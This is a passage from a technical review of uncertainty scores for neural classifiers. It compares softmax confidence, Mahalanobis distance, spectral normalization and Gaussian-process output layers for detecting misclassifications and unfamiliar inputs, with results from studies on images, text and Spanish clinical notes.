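Across the six datasets, softmax had the smaller area on all 12 tests with known classes, and distance had the smaller area on most of the tests with new classes. Distance's lead on the new-class tests was usually modest, even though these tests favored it. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified familiar images from them to keep the focus on the new classes, so a score was not penalized for ranking familiar errors poorly.

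They also found a rounding problem that makes softmax scores look worse than they are. When a network is very confident, many of its largest probabilities are rounded to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, using 64-bit instead of the usual 32-bit numbers raised the vision transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. The same problem could affect a text classifier whose largest probabilities are nearly all close to 1.

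Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods built to detect unfamiliar images also help find errors on familiar ones. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared six such methods with the largest softmax probability, averaging over three runs. All six had a lower AUROC for detecting errors than the softmax probability did, in every combination of network and dataset. The gap ranged from almost nothing to 18 percentage points.

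The six scores did not include the Mahalanobis distance, but they did include the energy score, which has a similar weakness. The energy score is computed by exponentiating the logits, adding up the results and taking the logarithm. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities, just as adding the same amount to every squared distance changes the distance score but not the probabilities. For detecting the errors of a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-100, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.77 and the softmax score had 0.85. Both scores came from the same trained network, so a change in the classifier can't explain the gap.

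In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) used the scores as filters. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar inputs. Across two kinds of network on each task, the AUROC for detecting these unfamiliar images was 0.73 to 0.77 for the distance score and 0.49 to 0.56 for softmax. For detecting wrong diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.62 for the distance score and 0.62 to 0.66 for softmax.

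Each filter discarded the less certain predictions, using a threshold set from the scores of held-out familiar images. Filtering by distance removed many of the images with rulers or annotations, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than with no filter, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Filtering by softmax improved accuracy but left the share of unfamiliar images about the same. Applying both filters in turn gave the most trustworthy predictions, but it also discarded more.

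Accuracy fell after filtering, so distance did worse than the random rejection assumed in the invented example. The evidence is thin, because the held-out familiar sets had only about 55 ultrasound images and 140 skin photographs. Anthony and Kamnitsas also took their distances from an early layer of the network, where rulers are easiest to detect but features may carry less information about the diagnosis than in the last hidden layer. However, they report that distance had the same weakness at every layer they tried.

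Li and colleagues measured the benefit of adding a second threshold. Their system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the image is familiar and the softmax score indicates that the label is reliable. The table gives areas for a transformer trained on ImageNet, again as average error rates in percent. Accepting an unfamiliar image always counts as an error.

| Rejection rule | With similar unfamiliar images | With very different unfamiliar images |
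|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Distance alone | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| Both, with two thresholds | 22.6 | 7.7 |

The two scores do about equally well alone, and using both removes about a fifth of the errors when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, distance alone did much worse than softmax, and adding it to softmax helped by less than 4%. Some of the gain comes from how Li and colleagues calculate the area. At each level of coverage, they use the best pair of thresholds for the test images, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

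An operator has to choose thresholds in advance. In a separate test, Li and colleagues chose them using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then applied them to handwritten digits. The second score in this test was ReAct, a method based on trimmed activations, instead of distance. They graded the result by F1, which here balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0, and softmax alone gave 24.4. With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9, so choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar data lowered F1 more than leaving out the second score did. Combining the ranks of two scores into one number would remove the second threshold, but the remaining one could still be chosen on the wrong kind of data.

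### Mixed traffic in text experiments

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a single threshold on mixed text. They trained a BERT model to answer questions by selecting words from a passage, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other collections. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

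The same softmax probability corresponded to higher accuracy on SQuAD questions than on unfamiliar ones. At 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time elsewhere. A single threshold therefore let through too many unfamiliar questions. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48% of the questions, whereas a perfect ranking would have let it answer 75%.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the five largest probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. They trained it on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from a collection not used in the test. At the same accuracy, the system could now answer 56% of the questions, or 52% without passage length as an input. Passage lengths differ greatly between collections, so this input probably helped the second model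 recognize unfamiliar questions.

The second model's advantage was close to zero when all the questions came from SQuAD or none did, and larger when SQuAD questions were mixed with others. Softmax can rank errors reasonably well within either kind of text, which fits most of Khallaf and Sharoff's results on sentences from new sources. Problems arise when its scores are compared across the two kinds. Kamath and colleagues also tried an outlier detector as the rejection rule, but it did poorly.

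Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result with a better detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They had a large language model write examples of unfamiliar text and trained a detector to recognize such text as a third class, alongside toxic and harmless comments. They then used the detector to decide which predictions of an ordinary toxicity classifier to reject. When they rejected a fifth of the texts in a mixture of ordinary comments and ToxiGen statements, the detector removed 60% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34% for DICE, a score based on the classifier's logits. The detector also left fewer errors than softmax and the other scores. Rejecting unfamiliar text can thus be the better use of a threshold when the detector is good and the classifier often fails on that text, as in the invented example with contracts. Abbas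 and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance.

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, studied text classifiers that can label a text "unknown". Their system compares a text's vector with one typical vector per class and accepts the text if the closest match is similar enough. It can accept an unknown text, reject a known one or choose the wrong class, and a good uncertainty score should flag all three errors.

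The obvious uncertainty score is the gap between the text's similarity and the acceptance threshold, where a smaller gap means higher uncertainty. Erlygin and Zaytsev compared it with a predicted spread, which is large when the text itself is hard to place, and with a small network that combines the spread with information about the classes. The table shows how well each score ranked errors when the system accepted 10% of unknown texts, on a scale from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

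| Dataset | Gap to threshold | Predicted spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| AG News (topics) | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| PAN (authors) | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| CLINC150 (intents) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

On three datasets the gap was worse than random. This is probably because a strict threshold rejects many known texts, some by a wide margin, and the gap marks these wrong rejections as safe. When the system accepted half of the unknown texts, the gap scored between 0.39 and 0.79. The combined score was the best in 24 of the 25 settings that Erlygin and Zaytsev tried. However, its network was trained on examples of right and wrong decisions, while the simpler scores had no such training. The comparison shows that combining information helps, but it doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from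 the extra training.

### Correct answers that may still deserve rejection

All these results depend on whether a correct answer to an unfamiliar input counts as a success. Guérin and colleagues argue that it should, because a system that discards correct predictions is less available to its users. Kamath and colleagues likewise call abstaining on every unfamiliar question too conservative when the model answers many of them correctly.

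Zhu and colleagues write that in safety-sensitive uses a person should handle both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. But they define unfamiliar inputs as members of new classes, for which no available label can be right, so their argument doesn't cover restaurant reviews that the film classifier labels correctly. Anthony and Kamnitsas offer a reason for a person to handle unfamiliar inputs even when the model labels them correctly. When they edited the rulers and annotations out of their images and ran the networks again, some diagnoses that had been correct became wrong. These cases made up a larger share of the unfamiliar images after filtering by softmax. If another hospital used rulers differently, those diagnoses could become wrong without any drop in confidence.

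Rejecting a text can be justified even when the classifier's reasons are sound, if errors are much worse than checks. If an error is five times as bad as a check, c is 0.2, and the operator should reject any text with more than a 20% chance of a wrong label. Unfamiliar texts with a 50% error rate should then all go to a person, including the half with correct labels, unless some score can pick out a group with an error rate below 20%. The harm from errors is enough to justify this, so correct answers don't have to be counted as failures.

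The same rule can favor accepting unfamiliar text. The RoBERTa model that Arora, Huang and He trained on film reviews labeled 94% of Yelp reviews correctly, so having a person check all of those reviews would be worthwhile only if an error cost about 17 times as much as a check. But an operator can't know the classifier's accuracy on new text until someone has labeled a sample of it. Until then, where errors are expensive, it is safer to assume the classifier will do badly.

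## Spectral normalization for distance-preserving features

The distance score can flag a contract only if the network gives it a feature vector far from those of the film reviews. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because the network can discard everything about a text that doesn't help separate positive reviews from negative ones without raising the loss. Suppose the classifier learned only to weigh words of praise against words of complaint. It might then give a contract that mentions an outstanding balance and a superior court the same feature vector as a rave review, and no density estimate could distinguish the two. Pearce and colleagues attributed the mistakes that a density-based score still makes on unfamiliar images to this problem, called feature collapse.

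Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a two-dimensional example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two Gaussian clusters, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point originally far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization kept the relative distances between the points.

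### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Those two changes are meant to make the network satisfy a two-sided condition, called bi-Lipschitz, for every pair of inputs x and x′:

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of x, K_L and K_U are positive constants, and d is the distance between inputs in the outer terms and between feature vectors in the middle term. Feature collapse violates the left-hand inequality because it maps distant inputs to nearby feature vectors. The right-hand inequality prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the feature vector, a sensitivity that Mukhoti and colleagues associate with poor generalization.

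There are several ways to enforce the condition. A penalty on the network's slope is easy to add to the loss, but van Amersfoort and colleagues found it less stable in training. Networks built from reversible layers can guarantee both inequalities, at a high cost in memory. The usual choice is the cheaper one that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combined with a Gaussian-process output layer. It relies on residual blocks, which add their input to the result of a computation g (the residual branch):

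h(x) = x + g(x)

For two inputs, the outputs therefore differ by

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α. The second bracket is then at most α times as long as the first, so it can shorten or lengthen the total by at most that much:

(1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖

If α is below 1, both inequalities hold with positive constants. The lower bound depends on the added x, because a layer that computed g alone could send every input to the same point without increasing any distances. If α is exactly 1, g(x) = −x is allowed, and the block then outputs zero for every input.

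The bounds multiply from block to block, so they loosen quickly. The table gives the smallest and largest factors by which 12 blocks, the number in BERT-base, could change a distance.

| α | Least factor | Greatest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

With α at 0.5, two inputs could still end up 4,096 times closer together than they started. Lowering α to 0.1 makes the guarantee useful, but each block can then barely change its input.

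For text, Liu and colleagues want the network to preserve a distance that reflects meaning, such as the similarity of two sentences. But the proof concerns the vectors that enter the first block, which in a transformer represent individual tokens. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a long review changes one of these vectors, whereas a paraphrase with the same meaning changes nearly all of them.

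### Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value

A simple residual branch multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function. If the activation function doesn't stretch distances, the branch can't stretch them by more than W does. W can stretch a vector by at most a factor of ν, the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalization divides W by ν, or by a multiple of it, after each training step.

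Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It triples any vector along (1, 1) and leaves any vector along (1, −1) as it was, so its singular values are 3 and 1. For a large matrix, computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, and developers use power iteration instead. Start with any vector of length 1, multiply it by W, record the length of the product, scale the product back to length 1, and repeat. (In general one alternates between W and its transpose, which are the same for this matrix.)

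| Multiplication | Vector | Product | Length of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.236 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | (2.236, 1.789) | 2.864 |
| 3 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.186, 2.030) | 2.984 |
| 4 | (0.733, 0.680) | (2.146, 2.094) | 2.998 |

Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along (1, 1) three times as much as the part along (1, −1), so the vector turns toward (1, 1) and the length approaches 3. Dividing W by 3 gives a matrix with rows (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), whose singular values are 1 and 1/3. This matrix doesn't stretch any vector, but it shrinks vectors along (1, −1) to a third of their length.

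The power-iteration estimate of a weight matrix's spectral norm never exceeds the true value, so dividing by it before it converges leaves the matrix slightly too large. This error is usually small during training, because the weights change slowly and each step can resume from the last vector. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes an implementation that runs one iteration per batch.

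Liu and colleagues shrink W only when its norm exceeds a chosen cap c, and they reduce the norm to c instead of 1. The proof needs a cap below 1, but they report that convolutional layers, which image networks use, worked best with a looser one. Hofman and colleagues set the cap to 6 in their benchmark. With α at 6, the lower bound 1 − α is negative and guarantees nothing.

Other layers can undo the cap as well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, a rescaling step in most image networks, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that 95% of its channels stretched them by a factor greater than 1. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, conclude that the theory linking these methods to the bi-Lipschitz condition holds only under conditions that real networks don't meet. They prove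 instead that, for images, the methods preserve distances between the coarse, slowly varying parts of two pictures. A sequence of words has no obvious counterpart to these coarse parts.

### Whether normalization prevents collapse

The most striking result for these constraints is on images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks with a Gaussian-process output on CIFAR-10 and used them to detect photographs of house numbers. One method had an AUROC of 0.50 without the constraints and 0.96 with them. But the unconstrained network was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet, which has them, so the two differed in their whole architecture as well as in normalization.

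Mukhoti and colleagues varied normalization separately. The table gives the AUROC of their density-based score, averaged over 25 runs.

| Network | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
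| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 |

Normalization made almost no difference on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This is expected if the lower bound comes from those connections. On the Wide ResNet, normalization added between 0 and 0.05. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may account for most of the benefit, although the two networks also differ in accuracy and many other ways.

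Transformers already have residual connections, so normalization might have less collapse to prevent. On the CLINC dialog requests, Ren and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.98 with the distance score on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Liu and colleagues tested normalization on a BERT trained on the same collection, but they computed uncertainty from the model's outputs instead of from distances. With an ordinary output layer, normalization raised the AUROC for unsupported requests from 0.897 to 0.922, but it lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 95.4% and the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, from 0.757 to 0.733. With a Gaussian-process output layer, it raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969. Normalization therefore seems to help most when the output layer itself uses distances. These tests all measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not how well a score ranks errors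 on familiar ones.

### One normalized matrix in the classification head

In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalization to misclassification detection on text, expecting the distance score to benefit from features that preserve distance. They normalized only one matrix, in the linear layer of the classification head, which is the small part added on top of the pre-trained transformer. They report that the BERT version of Liu and colleagues' method also normalizes only one matrix there.

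During fine-tuning, power iteration estimates ν at every step, and the network uses W/ν in place of W. After training, the team computes h = (W/ν)z + b for every training text, where z is the layer's input vector and b is its added constant, and fits the centroids and the shared covariance to these vectors. A new text gets the usual distance score. The table shows the areas under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA (lower is better), averaged over six seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

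| Task | Softmax | Softmax, normalized | Distance | Distance, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 22.32 (8.08) | 18.83 (3.89) | 13.69 (1.25) | 13.44 (1.28) |
| SST-2 | 17.93 (3.84) | 19.02 (6.07) | 13.08 (2.58) | 11.77 (1.33) |
| CoLA | 49.48 (3.71) | 81.25 (12.56) | 41.73 (1.45) | 40.07 (3.62) |
| CoNLL-2003, by word | 6.08 (0.62) | 7.46 (1.39) | 10.33 (3.55) | 7.21 (1.34) |
| CoNLL-2003, by sentence | 18.81 (3.35) | 20.13 (3.50) | 17.05 (5.07) | 17.29 (3.58) |

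On MRPC, switching from softmax to distance reduces the area by 8.6, and normalization reduces it by another 0.25, about a fifth of the standard deviation across seeds. On SST-2, the gain from normalization is 1.31, which is about half the standard deviation of the unnormalized score and about equal to that of the normalized one. Averaging over six seeds reduces this variation, but the gains on SST-2 and CoLA are still only about as large as their standard errors. Normalization also hardly changes the share of pairs in which a correct prediction was scored as more uncertain than a wrong one, which falls from 1.88% to 1.85% on MRPC and from 1.96% to 1.95% on CoLA.

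The results for DeBERTa are somewhat better. Normalization reduced the area from 14.7 to 12.4 on MRPC, from 12.5 to 11.1 on SST-2 and from 55.3 to 52.5 on CoLA, each time by about one and a half standard errors. On CoNLL-2003 it made both results slightly worse. No single gain on the three classification tasks is convincing, but the area fell in all six cases (three tasks, two models). If normalization made no difference and the six cases were independent, the area would fall in all of them one time in 64.

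So there may be a small real improvement, but normalization may not be the cause. The team tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data separately with and without normalization. On SST-2, for example, ELECTRA trained for seven passes with normalization and 15 without, at a learning rate five times as high. The team also tuned the normalized method to get a small risk-coverage area on held-out data, but mentions no such tuning for distance alone.

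The largest gain in the table is for ELECTRA on word labeling, where the model trained for 13 passes with normalization and six without. On the same task, DeBERTa trained for three passes with normalization and 12 without, and the normalized score was slightly worse. Both results fit the pattern in which the distance score does better after longer training, but SST-2 with ELECTRA and CoLA with DeBERTa go against it. An experiment that changed only the normalization could easily separate its effect from that of training length, since normalization involves one matrix.

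### Rescaling cancels out of the distance

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the normalization does what its name suggests. Suppose that the vectors z entering the layer have class centroids m_c and shared covariance S. After the layer computes h = Wz + b, the centroids are Wm_c + b and the covariance is WSWᵀ. If W has an inverse, the squared distance from h to a centroid is

(z − m_c)ᵀ Wᵀ (WSWᵀ)⁻¹ W (z − m_c) = (z − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m_c)

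W and b cancel out, so the score is the same after the layer as before it. With one feature, a text 6 units from the centroid of a class with a standard deviation of 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36/4 = 9. Dividing the feature by 3 puts the text 2 units away and reduces the variance to 4/9, so the squared distance is still 4/(4/9) = 9.

Dividing W by ν in a finished network and refitting the Gaussians would therefore leave every distance score unchanged. Any benefit has to come through training, where the cap changes the gradients and hence the weights learned in this layer and the ones below it. Those changes could well matter. The normalized network did behave differently on CoLA, where the area for the softmax score rose by 64%, though it also trained for 15 passes instead of eight. But such an effect is a form of regularization, and the argument about preserving distance doesn't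 predict its direction.

The same algebra suggests that the bi-Lipschitz condition is the wrong target for this score. An invertible layer could shrink one direction a thousandfold, badly distorting Euclidean distances, and the refitted covariance would give that direction its full weight again. The Mahalanobis distance gets worse only when the network loses information or distorts it in a nonlinear way that one covariance matrix can't undo. A Gaussian-process layer that uses Euclidean distances can benefit more from the condition.

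Normalizing one matrix can't prevent such a loss anyway. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) discards the second coordinate of every vector, and dividing the matrix by its spectral norm, 3, doesn't change that. The head's linear layer has no residual connection around it to provide a lower bound on the distances between outputs. And if the transformer below has already mapped a contract and a rave review to the same z, no change to W can separate them.

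### Constraining the whole transformer

Extending the guarantee to the rest of the network would require bounding self-attention, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues say in their conclusion that the guarantees don't hold for self-attention in general, and they leave this to future work.

It is hard to bound how much attention amplifies a change in its input, because attention weights depend on products of token vectors. Take three tokens, each represented by a single number, with values 0, s and −s. For the first token, attention computes a weighted average of all three values, where each value's weight is proportional to the exponential of that value times the first token's value. At 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. Moving the first token from 0 to a small positive number t gives s more weight, and the average changes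 by about t(2s² + 1)/3. With s at 10 that is 67 times the change in the input, and with s at 100 it is about 6,700 times, so no single bound holds for every s. Real transformers keep their vectors within limits, so a finite bound exists, but nothing keeps it below 1.

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this with a redesigned transformer, LRFormer, in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*. Citing earlier work in which spectral normalization inside attention made training extremely slow, they changed the attention formula instead. In LRFormer, the weight between two tokens depends on the squared distance between their projected vectors, divided by a quantity that grows with the size of the vectors. A setting, α (unrelated to the stretching factor above), controls how strongly the weights can respond.

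They then derive a limit on how much a whole layer can stretch distances. The limit accounts for attention, the two feed-forward matrices, the activation function (which can stretch distances by a factor of about 1.13) and layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. With 768 features and typical settings, their formula gives a factor of about 240,000 for layer normalization alone. Each layer applies it twice, so the overall limit is too large to be much use in predicting how the network behaves.

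The paper calls the result bi-Lipschitz but derives only this upper limit. Like BERT, LRFormer applies layer normalization after each residual addition. Layer normalization gives a vector and its double almost exactly the same output, so it removes the lower bound that the residual connection would have supplied.

LRFormer may still work better than its theory suggests, as the image networks did. All of its experiments are on images, apart from a plot of its uncertainty on the two-moons data. The table gives the AUROC for detecting house numbers with small six-layer transformers.

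| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| With the method of Liu and colleagues | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| LRFormer | 0.850 | 0.842 |

LRFormer's lead over the older method is uncertain on CIFAR-10, where results vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, but clearer on CIFAR-100. Starting from pre-trained weights raised LRFormer's CIFAR-10 figure from 0.850 to 0.913, a gain almost three times its lead over the older method. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger version on CIFAR-100 and tested it on the similar images of CIFAR-10, it detected them slightly less well than the older method had in published results.

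LRFormer's probabilities were also better calibrated than those of other forms of attention at similar accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, against 6.6 for ordinary attention. Calibration doesn't show how well a score ranks errors, and Ye and colleagues did not measure that. They could reuse pre-trained weights only for the parts of the network that kept their structure, which is a practical obstacle for text because much of a text classifier's accuracy comes from pre-trained attention.

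### Ambiguous texts are close to begin with

Even a network that preserved distance perfectly might rank errors on ambiguous text no better. The mixed film review resembles thousands of training reviews before it enters the network, so a distance-preserving network would place it among them. Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density overlapped for clear and ambiguous digits even in a network with both residual connections and spectral normalization. The same network separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.999, against 0.89 for a VGG-16 and 0.71 for LeNet, a small older network. Using both constraints was therefore associated with much better detection of unfamiliar pictures.

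Strict constraints could even make the distance score worse at catching boundary errors. The score catches these errors when the classes form tight clusters far apart, which requires the network to pull together reviews that share only their verdict. The bi-Lipschitz condition limits how far it can do so. If two positive reviews are as far apart in the input as a positive and a negative one, the mixed pair can be at most K_U/K_L times as far apart in feature space as the positive pair. With 12 residual blocks and α at 0.1, that ratio is about 11. With α at 0.5, it is over 500,000, which is too large to constrain the network in practice, but the condition then guarantees almost no protection against collapse either.

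Preserving distance is more likely to help detect errors on unusual texts from the familiar domain. If sarcasm was rare in the training data, for example, a network that kept sarcastic reviews apart from sincere ones would at least give the distance score a difference to detect. Normalization should therefore help most where many errors are on unusual texts and least where the labels are debatable. The 2023 experiments on ambiguous tasks are consistent with the prediction about debatable labels, since every network had a normalized layer and distance still did far worse than softmax on the Amazon reviews. However, the experiments included no unnormalized networks for comparison.

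### A test on Spanish clinical notes

*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) later used the normalized distance score in a system that reads patients' records and predicts whether a doctor would suspect HIV. The records came from one hospital near Madrid and covered 13,642 patients, of whom 1,373 formed the test set. The researchers removed explicit mentions of HIV, so the classifier had to rely on indirect signs such as other infections.

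They trained one kind of network with spectral normalization in the head and another without it. On the normalized network, they compared the distance score with Monte Carlo dropout and with an ensemble of ten networks, which takes about ten times as much compute to run. The table gives the areas under the risk-coverage curve, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Network | Uncertainty from | Area | Interval |
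|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Distance | 0.012 | 0.006–0.020 |
| Normalized | Dropout | 0.011 | 0.006–0.016 |
| Normalized | Ensemble | 0.006 | 0.004–0.008 |
| Not normalized | Dropout | 0.007 | 0.005–0.009 |
| Not normalized | Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.005–0.010 |

In a single run, the distance score ranked errors about as well as dropout on the same kind of network. The ensemble's area was half as large, although the intervals overlap slightly. Dropout did somewhat better on the network without normalization. Like the MRPC comparison, this one doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the two networks also had different training losses. The study also doesn't report the distance score without normalization or the plain softmax score of a single network.

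The distance score here also differs from the 2022 version in that it allows several centroids per class, measures the distance only to those of the predicted class, and scales every feature vector to length 1. This scaling is nonlinear, so its effect doesn't cancel. Müller and Hein found that scaling alone improved the detection of unfamiliar images, with no change to training. If the clinical score is better than an ordinary distance score, the scaling might be the reason.

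Morales-Sánchez and colleagues use the distance as a veto alongside a probability-based check, which accepts a record only when a single label is plausible at a chosen risk level (5% in the results below). The F2 score, which penalizes missed suspicions more than false alarms, is calculated only on the accepted records.

| Rule | Records accepted | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance veto alone | 98.8% | 0.831 |
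| Probability check alone | 92.6% | 0.902 |
| Both | 91.3% | 0.913 |

They call the first row a catastrophic drop in safety that shows why distance alone is not enough. But they set the veto's threshold at the 99th percentile of distances among correctly classified validation records, so the veto was bound to accept nearly everything. A fair comparison would have made both rules reject the same number of patients. Adding the veto to the probability check removed about 18 more patients and raised F2 by 0.011, well within the confidence intervals.

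The records that the veto did catch were unusual. Psychiatric terms and the brand name of a contraceptive implant were among the words that most influenced the classifier's predictions for them, but these words had almost no influence in the validation records.

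## Output layers that put distance into the class probabilities

In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines spectral normalization with a new output layer. The layer's class probabilities move toward an even split as a text gets further from the training data. If SNGP works as intended, an ordinary softmax score computed from these probabilities will flag both the mixed film review and the contract with a single threshold.

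### An even split for unfamiliar text

Liu and colleagues start from a worst-case argument. The training data determine the label frequencies for familiar text only, so the label of an unfamiliar text could turn out to be whichever one costs the classifier most. Under log loss and similar measures, the predictions with the smallest worst-case loss are

p(y | x) = P(familiar | x) × p(y | x, familiar) + P(unfamiliar | x) × 1/K

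where K is the number of classes. Suppose a two-class model gives a text a 0.98 probability of being positive, but the text has only a 20% chance of being familiar. The best probability is then 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.60.

SNGP never computes the chance that a text is familiar. It produces a similar effect by attaching a variance to each logit.

### From a Gaussian process to an output layer

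A Gaussian process treats the logit as an unknown function of the feature vector h. Before training, the logits of any set of texts follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, and the covariance between two of them depends on how far apart their feature vectors are:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

This covariance is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A training label therefore carries information about nearby texts and almost none about distant ones. For a text far from every training text, the expected logit returns to 0 and its variance to the starting value.

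The exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training text, which for 15,000 requests means 225 million entries, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of texts. Liu and colleagues avoid this with random Fourier features. They draw D random vectors w_j from a normal distribution and D random angles b_j between 0 and 2π, freeze them, and compute

φ_j(h) = √(2/D) × cos(w_j · h + b_j)

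Multiplying these features for two texts and adding up the products gives

φ(h) · φ(h′) = (1/D) × sum over j of [cos(w_j · (h − h′)) + cos(w_j · (h + h′) + 2b_j)]

The second cosine averages to zero because the angles are random. The first averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the covariance above. With BERT's setting of D = 2,048, the error for two distant texts is typically about 0.02. The logit is a weighted sum of the D features, and ordinary training can learn the weights together with the rest of the network.

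One more pass over the training data gives the variance. Liu and colleagues approximate the uncertainty about the weights by a normal distribution centered on their trained values (a Laplace approximation). For two classes, the variance of a new text's logit is

v(h) = φ(h)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(h), with P = I + sum over training texts i of p_i(1 − p_i) φ(h_i)φ(h_i)ᵀ

Each training text adds to P in the direction of its own features, which lowers the variance for texts like it. This effect is scaled by p_i(1 − p_i), so it shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. If n training texts share the same features and the same predicted probability p, the variance there is about 1/(1 + np(1 − p)). Ten texts with a probability of 0.5 lower it to 0.29, whereas a thousand texts with a probability of 0.9997 lower it only to 0.77. The logit is less certain when the prediction is confident, because a logit of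 7 or 10 would fit the labels about as well as 8. The variance therefore depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on distance, and it can be lowest where familiar texts are ambiguous.

### Shrinking the logits

The 2020 experiments turned the mean and variance into probabilities by drawing ten random logits and averaging the results. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, replaced the sampling with a formula that divides each logit by

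√(1 + πv/8)

before the softmax. The constant comes from approximating the S-shaped curve that turns a logit into a probability by the cumulative normal curve with the same slope at zero. The average of that curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula.

The table applies the division to a classifier with two classes and a single logit.

| Variance | Logit 8 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
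| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9989 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 at any variance, so a text on the boundary stays maximally uncertain however familiar it is. An ordinary output layer gives a contract with a logit of 8 a probability near 1, but at a variance of 100 the probability falls to 0.78. A normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 10 is below zero about a fifth of the time. A threshold that rejects everything under 0.8 would reject both texts.

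The table holds the logit fixed, but in a Gaussian process the expected logit also shrinks with distance. Suppose the starting variance is 100 and a single training text has a known logit of 8. A text at distance 1 from it has an expected logit of 4.9 and a variance of 63, so its probability is 0.72. At distance 2, the probability is 0.54.

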